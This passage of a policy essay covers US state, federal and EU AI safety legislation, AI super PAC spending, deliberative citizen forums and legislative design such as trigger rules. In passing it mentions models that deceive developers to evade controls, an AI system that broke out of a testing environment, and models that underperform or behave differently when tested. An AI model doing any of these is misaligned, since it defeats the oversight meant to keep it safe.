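New York went through a similar process more quickly. Assemblymember Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes sponsored the RAISE Act, which originally barred companies from releasing a frontier model that carried an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The state Senate passed it 58 to 1 in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul wanted a bill much closer to SB 53, and the sponsors agreed to amend theirs before she signed it that December. Hochul presented the result as a common standard for the country's two leading technology states.

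| | SB 1047 (vetoed, 2024) | SB 53 (law, 2025) | RAISE Act (as amended) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers of models that cost over $100 million to train | Frontier developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Much the same as SB 53 |
| Releasing a dangerous model | Banned | Not banned, but companies must publish a safety plan and follow it | Not banned, but companies must publish a safety plan and follow it |
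| Yearly outside audit | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours |
| Largest fine | 10% of the training cost for a first violation that causes harm, 30% for later ones | $1 million a violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

SB 53 left out the parts of SB 1047 that could have stopped a release, along with most of the financial penalty. Under SB 1047, the maximum fine for a first violation would have been $10 million for a model that cost $100 million to train, and it would have risen with training cost. Under SB 53, the maximum is $1 million, which is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company subject to all of the law's requirements.

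In return, SB 53 became law, unlike SB 1047. It also covers some dangers that a release ban could miss. Companies must tell the state about catastrophic risks from models they use only internally, and about any model that deceives its developers to get around their controls. If experts disagree because they lack evidence about how often control fails, these reports are the evidence they need. But the state will depend on companies to notice and describe their own failures, since the law doesn't require anyone else to check.

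Newsom's signing of SB 53 also casts doubt on one of the reasons he gave for the veto. He objected to choosing models by their size and cost, yet SB 53 covers only models above a threshold of computing power and puts its heaviest duties on companies with large revenues. He may have changed his mind after hearing the experts, who discussed thresholds at length, but it seems more likely that he cared less about the threshold than about the ban, the audits and the fines.

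Legislators also deferred only partly to the working group. An earlier version of SB 53 required outside audits from 2030, but legislators dropped that clause before the final vote. The group had recommended outside assessment, though it did not insist that the law require it. Legislators followed the experts on disclosure, which the companies could accept, but did not require audits, which the companies disliked.

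Both governors asked for weaker bills than their legislatures had passed, and the nature of the office helps explain why. A governor answers for the whole state's economy and budget, and companies have only one person to lobby. A legislator can vote for a popular bill with little risk when the governor is likely to soften it. The 32 to 1 and 58 to 1 votes in the two state Senates therefore probably overstate how many legislators were ready to take responsibility for the stronger bills.

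### The fight over state laws

In May 2025 the US House passed a large tax and spending bill that contained a ten-year moratorium on enforcing most state laws about AI. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia voted for the bill but later said she had not known about the clause and would have voted no if she had. Technology companies and investors wanted the moratorium because they feared having to obey fifty different sets of rules. Forty state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors opposed it. A poll for the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group, found that voters opposed it by about three to one.

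On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Senators agreed less than that count suggests. Ted Cruz of Texas, who had championed the moratorium, joined the majority after his compromise with Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee fell apart. Blackburn's stated worries were children online and musicians whose voices AI can copy, and hardly anyone defended state laws mainly as protection against catastrophe. The vote is good evidence that senators will listen when constituents, governors and a well-organised group of parents all object, but it is little evidence of what they would do on the testing bill, where most of the pressure comes from one side.

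Supporters of preemption, a federal law's power to override state laws on the same subject, tried again that autumn by seeking to add it to the annual defence bill, but failed. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. In March 2026 the White House released a framework for preemption, which AI Tool Briefing's *Great American AI Act* describes as four pages of policy direction with no enforcement mechanism.

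### The FRONTIER Act

Two members of the House then tried to trade preemption of state laws for safeguards. On 4 June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. Days earlier Trump had signed an order that set up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, according to Mollenkamp of CQ Roll Call. The draft went further, with audits of the largest developers twice a year, and would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years (Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026)). Labour unions and consumer advocates objected, and House Democrats rejected it within hours. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought it did too little about the dangers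 of advanced AI.

Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. It would require the largest developers to undergo independent audits, report incidents and keep a risk-management framework, and would replace state rules on these subjects with one national standard. In the sponsors' joint announcement, Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), all six explain their support, and none mentions what voters want. Scott Peters, a California Democrat, credits "researchers, experts, and civil society advocates" with improving the bill. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, points to an AI system that had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week. Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, calls the situation a "four-alarm fire". Most of them also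 promise that the bill will protect American innovation.

These are the explanations of trustees who have listened to some experts. By December, Trahan was appealing to voters instead. In *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, Trahan (2026) claims that voters backed AI guardrails in the midterms and that Democrats should not wait until 2028 to deliver them. Both arguments can be sincere, but the second became much more useful after her party did well in the election.

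The bill moved slowly. Subramanyam pushed for a committee vote in September and for new language on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). OpenAI backed key parts of the bill in mid-September. The next day Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee, would not commit to a date and said the vote might have to wait until 2027, because "a bill of that magnitude needs work" (Politico, reposted in Mark, 2026, *No AI regulation until next year*). In the Senate, negotiators were considering a tougher draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, though it too would override state laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

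House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by 17 September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). One bill that cleared committee would write into law the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal office that tests AI models (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). This is a modest step, but the next administration can close an office that no law establishes. The biomedical authority that Congress created in 2006 was useful in 2020 partly because it had a law behind it.

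### The European Union

The European Parliament acted on AI before Europe had large AI companies of its own. The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act said almost nothing about general-purpose AI. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, members of the European Parliament added duties for the models behind such products. In November 2023, when French and German companies were trying to build their own models, France, Germany and Italy asked for voluntary codes of conduct instead. The final Act still requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Parliament passed it in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46.

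The legislators left the details to a code of practice, which independent experts drafted. Bengio led one of the groups that worked on safety. Elected members chose the aim and specialists worked out the means, which is close to the division of labour that Christiano recommends. Companies can comply in other ways, and Meta refused to sign the code.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed a revision, and in 2026 lawmakers agreed to postpone the rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as hiring, until December 2027 or later. Supporters argued that the technical standards were not ready and that Europe was falling behind. The main duties on the most capable models stayed in place. They fall on a handful of mostly American companies, whereas the postponed rules would have applied to thousands of European employers and manufacturers. The legislators may have judged that frontier models were more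 dangerous, but they were also relieving businesses that lobby them and employ their voters. American legislators face the opposite incentive, because the frontier companies are mostly in their country.

### Companies that ask for rules

In 2026 some of the pressure for legislation came from inside the industry. Employees signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July, and Dario Amodei went further in November in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and a government power to block risky training. He opposed a general pause but wanted companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

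David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry bends regulation to its own advantage, according to the December 2026 Axios story *AI leaders beg*. The suspicion is reasonable, since audits would burden small rivals more and a compulsory wait could keep the leading companies in their current order. But a wait would hurt the leader most, because it has the strongest model to put to work, and few companies would ask the government to block their own training runs just to hinder competitors. Whether the rules would work matters more than whether Amodei would gain from them, and legislators can deal with much of the problem in the drafting by exempting small developers and letting somebody other than the companies choose the evaluators.

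Companies also spent heavily on the midterms through super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections but cannot give the money to candidates. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national rules. Its largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. Stan reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026) that AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats.

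*The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) uses a different tracker, which shows $44.4 million from groups that want stronger rules and $27.9 million from the industry side, for a total of $72.3 million. Anthropic, an AI company, funded much of the campaign for stronger rules by giving $40 million to Public First's nonprofit arm. Tech workers and teachers' unions also gave money to that side.

The most expensive contest was the June primary for a New York House seat, in which Bores, the RAISE Act's co-sponsor, was a candidate. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. He lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. The industry's spending therefore did not put an opponent of safety rules in the seat, although legislators elsewhere may well have read the result as a warning about sponsoring such bills. Wiener, the sponsor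 of California's bills, won a House seat in November with Public First's support.

In the general election, Leading the Future lost all three competitive races it entered, by Gage's count. It won mostly in safe seats, which is little evidence of its influence. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) describes the same pattern in the cryptocurrency industry's larger super PAC, which advertised a 92 percent success rate. All 74 of the clear or likely favourites it backed won, but only 10 of its 18 candidates in competitive races did. The Democrats Public First backed won, and the Republicans it backed mostly lost. A third set of groups wants to make AI money politically damaging, and all 11 of its targets lost. Most of them were Republicans in a year when Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats, so, as Gage warns, it is hard to separate the effect of the money from the national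 swing.

Still, the results may change what legislators fear. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) reports that the industry groups aim to block state rules and punish the lawmakers who push them. That threat depends on legislators expecting the punishment to work, and they have now watched it fail in public.

### The trustee case for restraint

Officials who resist regulation can claim to be acting as the trustees Burke described. On this view, voters favour safety rules in polls because their answers have no consequences for them. A trustee has to consider what the rules would lead to, including delayed medicines, investment that goes elsewhere and the risk that China builds the most powerful systems first. Vice President JD Vance argued at an AI summit in Paris in February 2025 that worrying about safety would not win the future of AI. Officials who oppose new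 rules can also say that they are keeping a promise, since the 2024 Republican platform pledged to repeal President Biden's order on AI on the grounds that it held back innovation. Constituents partly agree with these officials, since most want the country to stay ahead of China.

Newsom made a milder version of the same case when he vetoed the bill. The argument is that a legislature that writes detailed rules for a new technology may address the wrong problem and make the real one harder to solve. That was a serious argument in 2024, when experts he respected disagreed about the bill. It is weaker now that his own working group has advised him and an AI system has broken out of a test environment.

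The argument about China is about speed, so it counts heavily against a ban of several years but very little against a duty to report incidents, which slows nobody down. China has also required companies to register public chatbots with the government since 2023. Those rules are mostly about political content, but they show that a rival can review products before release and still compete. The complaint about fifty sets of state rules is a good reason for one national standard, which the FRONTIER Act would provide, but a poor one for the ten-year moratorium the House passed with no federal standard behind it.

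The trustee case against a measure is therefore stronger the more expensive the measure is. An official who opposes expensive and cheap measures on the same grounds has probably not weighed them separately.

### Does weak attention explain the record?

Majorities of voters and many experts want more AI safeguards than any American legislature has enacted. The choice between following opinion and following expertise may therefore matter less here than the fact that voters rarely notice what legislators do. Some of the record fits this account well. On 16 September, the House passed a bill about the effect of data centers on electricity costs, which voters had been complaining about for months. The same day, Guthrie said that the FRONTIER Act might wait until 2027.

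The electricity bill also shows the limits of public attention. It would only require state regulators to consider a standard for charging data centers the full cost of new power, the Associated Press reported. Like the nuclear freeze, it let members show that they had heard the complaint without requiring much of anyone. More attention to AI safety might produce an equally weak law.

Experts are also less united than the claim suggests. They broadly agreed that governments should reduce the danger, but the best-known ones took opposite sides on SB 1047, the first real proposal for doing so. A legislator who wanted to defer to experts in 2024 could not have done so on that bill. People who agreed on safeguards still disagreed about preemption, which is a question about who should govern. Unions, state officials and safety groups objected to the Great American AI Act partly because of preemption,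 and more attention from voters wouldn't have settled that dispute.

Low voter attention probably explains why Guthrie could delay at little political risk, and why governors could remove the audits and release bans without much protest. It explains less about why legislators could not agree on a text. The midterms have also made it harder to say how little attention voters pay to AI. According to Gage, an NBC exit poll found that 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote, compared with the 1 percent in Cygnal's post-election poll. Voters in the NBC poll could name many factors, and the question combined AI with data centers. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* credits the Democratic victories partly to anxiety about AI. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, thinks AI did not decide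 people's votes outside certain local races and ballot measures, which fits the polling better.

### The Congress of 2027

Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027. Unpassed bills lapse when the old Congress ends, so the FRONTIER Act's sponsors will have to start again, and a Democrat will replace Guthrie as committee chair. Hashim expects a stronger bill to pass in the first few months of the year, with mandatory testing and approval of the most powerful models and a narrower override of state laws. He reasons that Democrats have less need to compromise, that members fear the industry's super PACs less, and that AI companies will soften their opposition because they want to be on good terms with the new majority.

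The forecast may be too confident about the Democrats. Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026), in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, expect the party to divide over AI, because it won with many kinds of candidate and little agreement on the issue. They also think voters will judge the new majority on whether its AI policies affect their daily lives. That would favour bills about electricity, jobs and children over the testing bill, because nobody would see the testing bill succeed.

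On the morning after the election, Hashim thought the Democrats might have 56 senators and as many as 261 representatives. They would then need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that most bills require. If Trump vetoed a bill, they would need two-thirds of each chamber to override him, which means 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives. Hashim thinks the defeat could make Trump more willing to sign, since he hates losing and may blame the advisers who steered him. But Sacks was still attacking Amodei's proposals a month after the election.

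## Can legislators learn what informed constituents would want, and get advice they can trust?

Most people polled on AI have not heard the arguments, and a member who turns to experts instead has to choose among them. Another option is to give some constituents the evidence, let them question people who disagree, and ask what they conclude. Political scientists call this a deliberative mini-public when organisers pick the group by lot or something close to it. A mini-public could show whether constituents still support the testing bill after an hour of hearing what it might cost, which a one-sentence poll question can't do.

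Mail to legislators' offices is a poor guide to what informed constituents would want. Neblo (2025), a political scientist at Ohio State University, estimated in testimony to Congress, *The Future of Constituent Engagement*, that only about one adult in seven had contacted a member of Congress in the previous year. More than 40 percent of the rest thought members did not care about their concerns.

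### An hour with the member

Neblo, Kevin Esterling and David Lazer tested a different format, the deliberative town hall, with 12 House members in 2006 and Senator Carl Levin of Michigan in 2008. The National Civic League's *The New Town Hall* describes the project as the first randomised trial with sitting members of Congress.

The researchers first surveyed a sample of constituents. A week later they sent them background reading drawn from nonpartisan sources, rewritten for a ninth-grade reader and shown to the member's staff for checking. They also invited some of the constituents, chosen at random, to meet the member online a week after the reading went out. In the House sessions, about 20 constituents typed in questions, a screener posted them roughly in order, and the member answered aloud for 35 minutes. After the member left, the constituents talked among themselves for another 25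 minutes. Everyone answered a survey a week later and another after the November election. Those who weren't invited had only the reading, so comparing the groups isolates the effect of the meeting.

The reading alone taught people something about immigration, the subject of the House sessions, and those who attended learned more. In *Means, Motive, and Opportunity in Becoming Informed About Politics*, Esterling, Neblo and Lazer (2011) attribute the gains mainly to people paying more attention to the issue in their own time. People who had known little about politics learned as much as those who had known a lot.

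*Field experiment evidence of substantive, attributional, and behavioral persuasion* (Minozzi, Neblo and colleagues, 2015) also measured the sessions' effects on opinions, trust and voting. On a 100-point scale, attending a House session moved constituents 14 points towards their member's position on a path to citizenship for undocumented immigrants. Levin's session, on the treatment of terrorism suspects, moved them 9 points towards his position on waterboarding. Opinions on related questions that hardly came up did not clearly change. Trust in the member rose by 12 points in the House sessions and 11 in Levin's, and intention to vote for the member rose by 14 and 11 points. Reported votes for the member rose by 10 and 13 points, but these increases could be due to chance. Supporters of the other party responded about as strongly as the member's own.

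These results should encourage a member who wants to explain an unpopular vote, as Pitkin's theory requires, but they are less helpful to a member who wants to learn what informed constituents think. Constituents moved towards their own member's view, so two districts could read the same briefing, meet members who disagree, and end up further apart. A member who wants to know how the evidence alone affects opinion could look at the people who only did the reading, or let specialists from both sides answer constituents' questions.

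One small session wins a legislator a negligible number of votes, since 10 percent of 20 people is two. The format has since grown. Neblo told Congress that it works with more than 7,000 people and that 94 percent of participants call it very valuable for democracy and would do it again. He also reported that a national forum led by Representatives Derek Kilmer and William Timmons produced the largest fall in hostility between the parties' supporters on record, equal to 38 years of increase. In Chile, forums on a draft constitution raised support for a common pension fund by 7 percent, and legislators pursued the policy even after voters rejected the draft.

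Neblo directs the institute that develops these forums. People who dislike political discussion rarely attend them. In his 2025 survey of 1,001 adults, more than 70 percent wanted to talk to members about important issues, but he warns that people overstate how much they will take part. The effects may also fade, since about half of Levin's gain in approval seems to have disappeared after three months.

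Committees can use the format too. The Institute for Democratic Engagement and Accountability's *SCMC Deliberative Town Hall* describes how a House select committee asked constituents for their views on recommendations it had not yet settled. The committee handling the testing bill could do the same with a draft.

Putting the briefing into the questionnaire is cheaper. The Program for Public Consultation (2025) opened a national survey on AI by describing the technology's benefits and the concerns about it. *Common Ground in the Battlegrounds?* (2026), by the same group, reports surveys in 39 competitive states and districts, so informed opinion can be measured in a single district. However, respondents can't ask questions, and whoever writes the briefing has a lot of influence over the answers.

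### Deliberative polls and assemblies on AI

James Fishkin of Stanford University developed the deliberative poll, in which a random sample answers the same questions before and after deliberating. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2024) describes a poll for Meta in which small groups work through proposals with arguments for and against each one. Software manages the queue of speakers and prompts quiet people to talk. The groups then question a panel of competing experts, so no single politician dominates.

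Taiwan's government used the method on 23 March 2024 to ask how large online platforms should deal with AI-generated misinformation. It sent 200,000 text messages, received 1,760 valid responses and brought 447 people together online for an afternoon. These are some of the results in Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs' *「Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity」Citizens’ Deliberative Assembly*:

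| Statement | Agreed before | Agreed after |
|---|---|---|
| AI has a positive effect on daily life | 67.2% | 76.5% |
| AI has a negative effect on daily life | 16.1% | 34.9% |
| Platforms that misuse AI should pay large fines | 89.9% | 85.5% |
| Government should suspend AI systems that break the standards until they pass review | 90.4% | 83.5% |
| Platforms should have to disclose their algorithms | 83.1% | 55.6% |

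Participants came to see more good and more harm in AI. Support for most of the rules fell slightly from a very high level, but the disclosure rule lost a third of its supporters. If American opinion changed the same way, support for independent testing would probably hold up after an afternoon of debate, but support for a particular clause might not. The comparison is loose, because fewer than 1 percent of the people who got a message responded, 35 percent of participants had graduate degrees, and the ministry reports no control group.

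Audrey Tang, Taiwan's digital minister at the time, says in an interview (archive.tw, 2025) that the legislature passed an electronic signature law in May and an anti-fraud law in July, although no party had a majority. But according to the ministry's report, the cabinet had recently proposed the anti-fraud bill, so the assembly probably made that law easier to pass rather than causing it.

American legislatures have been slower to use such advice. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes an October 2025 poll on Colorado's AI law, which dealt with automated decisions in areas such as hiring and housing. The poll included 202 people from across the country and 52 from Colorado, with 340 others as a control group. Meanwhile, Colorado's governor had asked business, education and consumer advocates to end a two-year dispute over the same law. TSS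 Colorado's *Working group reaches consensus on fixes to Colorado AI regulations* reports that they agreed on a replacement. In May 2026 the legislature passed a lighter law, by 57 to 6 in one chamber and 34 to 1 in the other, according to KUNC's *Colorado’s fierce two-year fight over AI regulation ends with watered-down law* (2026). Legislators needed a text that the organised groups would stop fighting, which a poll of citizens can't provide.

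Companies have also sought this kind of advice. Six of them, including Meta and Microsoft, worked with Stanford on a November 2025 forum about AI agents, which act on a user's behalf. The 503 participants, from the United States and India, preferred agents for low-risk tasks but were open to medical and financial uses if a person had to approve the final step (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*).

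In Snohomish County, Washington, 29 residents spent three weekends in 2026 deciding how their county government should use AI. Organisers chose them to match the population and paid each $500. KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026) reports that 35 recommendations reached the required 80 percent support, including an oversight board of experts, residents and county staff. The participants also argued about what error rate should make the county stop using a system. One group proposed anything above 15 percent, and others wanted a limit closer to 5. People who had never worked in AI could discuss such a cut-off sensibly. Two council members sponsored the project but promised only that the council would consider the results.

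None of these forums dealt with mass death. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* suggests that, on this subject, an assembly could judge how much risk is acceptable, set limits in advance on what officials may do in an emergency, and review their conduct afterwards. It should not diagnose a technical failure, because that takes speed, specialist knowledge and sometimes secrecy. Landemore, writing with Tang in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), calls for a worldwide assembly on how fast AI should advance. In Noema's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, Landemore concedes that there may not be time for a full one.

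### Who authorised the 447?

Cristina Lafont, a philosopher at Northwestern University, objects to letting such groups decide for everyone else. In *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020) she argues that a random sample can claim to speak for the public because it resembles the public, but deliberation is meant to change the participants' minds, and once it does, they no longer resemble everyone else. In Taiwan, support for disclosing algorithms fell from 83 percent of participants before deliberation to 56 percent afterward. Citizens who still want disclosure have no particular reason to think they would have changed their minds, so a law that followed the assembly would require them to defer blindly to strangers.

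The usual reply, developed by the political theorist Mark Warren and others, is that a mini-public can advise voters instead of deciding for them. People already take cues from parties, newspapers and friends. A panel of ordinary citizens with nothing to gain may be a better source than any of these, and voters remain free to ignore it. Oregon has used such panels since 2010. About two dozen voters study a ballot measure for several days and write a one-page statement, which the state prints in the pamphlet it sends to voters. In the first year, a panel opposed a measure on mandatory prison sentences by 21 to 3, but voters passed it with 57 percent.

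The reply works for Oregon because all the voters then vote. In Congress the member votes instead, so a member who cites a panel of 50 constituents as an instruction makes the mistake Lafont describes. The panel is still useful for the reasons it gives. If it turns against a clause that the polls favour, the member can publish the argument that changed the panelists' minds and see whether it persuades others in the district. Lafont's objection has less force against that use, since the public gets the reasons before the vote and can answer them.

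### The office Congress closed

Legislators, like constituents, can't question competing experts unless somebody finds good ones. Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 because it had few technical advisers of its own and relied heavily on the executive branch for technical advice. Six senators and six representatives, divided equally between the parties, governed the office. When a committee asked for a study, the staff assembled an advisory panel that included people on opposing sides, wrote a draft, sent it to outside reviewers and published a report. The OTA published about 750 reports, which set out options and their likely consequences but did not recommend one.

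Ashton Carter, one of its authors, later briefed senators on Soviet warheads. In 1984 he wrote a background paper for the OTA on Reagan's plan for a space-based missile defence, and concluded that the chance of a near-perfect shield was too remote to guide policy. The Defense Department wanted the OTA to withdraw the paper. The OTA had outside specialists review it again and stood by it, protection the AEC's scientists did not have in 1956.

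Republicans won both chambers in 1994 and wanted to show that they would cut Congress's own budget first. Critics said the Office of Technology Assessment was slow, that other bodies could do its work, and that it leaned towards the Democrats. It closed in September 1995. It had cost about $22 million a year, nearly $50 million in today's money, or about 14 cents per American. Congress never repealed the law that created the office and could revive it by funding it. The House tried to provide $6 million for this in 2019, but the final budget left the money out.

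Other bodies have taken over parts of the job. The Congressional Research Service answers members' questions quickly but does little original technical work. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, has produced technology assessments since 2002 and set up a science and technology team in 2019. Its legal right to agencies' records is an advantage. The National Academies write authoritative studies, but usually slowly and often at the request of the agencies whose work is being studied. None of these bodies has a board of legislators from both parties to choose the subjects and defend the results.

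A revived OTA would be most useful on questions whose answers change more slowly, such as which kinds of test reliably detect a dangerous ability and what an audit costs a small company. It would not settle the disagreements about AI, because a study that takes 18 months could describe models several generations old by the time it is published, and the OTA analysed other people's evidence instead of running its own experiments.

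### Testers who can talk to legislators

Government offices such as Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation now run experiments on frontier models, sometimes before release. They could give legislators findings that don't come from the companies. But both belong to executive departments and depend largely on companies' consent for access. Testers therefore have a reason to soften their reports to keep their access, and ministers who want investment have a reason to delay publishing them.

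Legislators could change this in the law that sets up the office. The law could give testers a right of access to the most capable models and require them to send their findings to the senior members of both parties on the relevant committees on the same day the department gets them. It could also protect testers who publish a dissent, with a secret annex for details that would help an attacker. The money should come from Congress, not from fees that companies negotiate. Landemore and Tang argue that if AI companies engage the evaluators they have promised to admit, and also define the risk thresholds, the results can't reassure a rival, let alone a rival government. Those results would do little more to reassure a senator who distrusts the companies.

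### Rules that wait for evidence

Congress can also postpone part of the decision by passing a trigger rule, which sets in advance what will happen if a test gives a certain result. For example, if a model gives a novice substantial help in making a pathogen, the law might bar the company from releasing it until testers confirm that its safeguards work. Legislators with very different forecasts can support the same rule. Suppose a delay would cost $10 billion. A member who puts the chance that any model will reach the threshold in the next two years at 1 percent expects the rule to cost $100 million. A member who puts it at 50 percent expects a cost of $5 billion, but also thinks the country will need the rule.

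California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act already use thresholds, but these are mainly based on the computing power used to train a model. Computing power is easy to measure, but a threshold based on it can miss dangerous small models, as Newsom objected when he vetoed SB 1047. A model's abilities are a more direct sign of danger but are harder to measure well, because a company could train a model to do badly on the test, and some models behave differently when they detect a test.

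Trigger rules are fairly good for accountability, because members vote on a definite threshold before anyone's product is at stake. But they also let a legislator take credit for a seemingly strict rule whose threshold no model will ever reach. Congress could guard against this by requiring testers to publish every year how close the best models are to the threshold.

A sunset clause makes a law expire on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it. It suits subjects where knowledge changes fast, and it lets sceptics vote for a rule without committing to it permanently. In theory it also makes members take responsibility for the law again, with better evidence, but the record is mixed. Much of the surveillance power in the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 was due to expire at the end of 2005, but Congress made most of it permanent in 2006. The liability cap for nuclear accidents was meant to be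 temporary, but it will be more than a century old when it next expires. Many pandemic preparedness provisions lapsed in 2023 with little public attention.

When few voters follow an issue, an expiry date favours whoever gains from inaction. AI companies that disliked the testing bill would only have to delay its renewal. A safer expiry clause would guarantee a recorded vote in both chambers before the expiry date and keep the rule in force until both have voted.

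### The agency route after *Loper Bright*

The third design lets an agency fill in the details. Colorado's working group did this by leaving the rulemaking to the state attorney general. Delegation can give legislators some deniability, as Fox and Jordan found, but requiring the agency to report reduces it. The law could make the agency explain each year which models it tested, what it blocked and what the delays cost, and require its head to answer questions in public. Federal agencies must already send new rules to Congress, which can cancel them by a simple majority in each chamber. But the president must sign the cancellation or Congress must override a veto, because in 1983 the Supreme Court struck down laws that let Congress overrule agencies by itself.

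In June 2024, the Supreme Court's decision in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* limited how far legislators can rely on agencies to interpret unclear laws. For forty years, under the *Chevron* doctrine, judges had accepted an agency's interpretation of an unclear law if it was reasonable. Judges must now decide for themselves what the law means. The case began when herring fishermen objected to paying up to about $710 a day for government observers on their boats, which the fisheries law did not clearly require. A law that put evaluators inside AI companies without stating who pays them would invite nearly the same lawsuit.

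The ruling still lets Congress expressly give an agency the power to define a term or to decide what is "appropriate". Judges then check mainly that the agency has stayed within that power and reasoned sensibly. An agency that tried to control frontier AI under a statute from the 1970s would have a much weaker legal case. Under a separate line of cases, including *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), agencies also need clear permission from Congress for decisions of great economic and political importance, and blocking the release of a major AI model could easily count as one.

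This has advantages and drawbacks for accountability. Members who want a strong regulator now have to write its powers into the bill, where constituents and opponents can read them. But vague wording often wins a bill its last few votes, and its meaning is now decided by judges, who never face an election and have no staff to test a model. Justice Elena Kagan, who dissented, had used AI as an example at the hearing, arguing that Congress knows it will leave gaps on such a subject and would rather have an agency fill them. The testing bill could meet much of this concern by ordering the agency to define "frontier model", letting it revise the definition as the technology changes, and stating whether the agency may stop a release.
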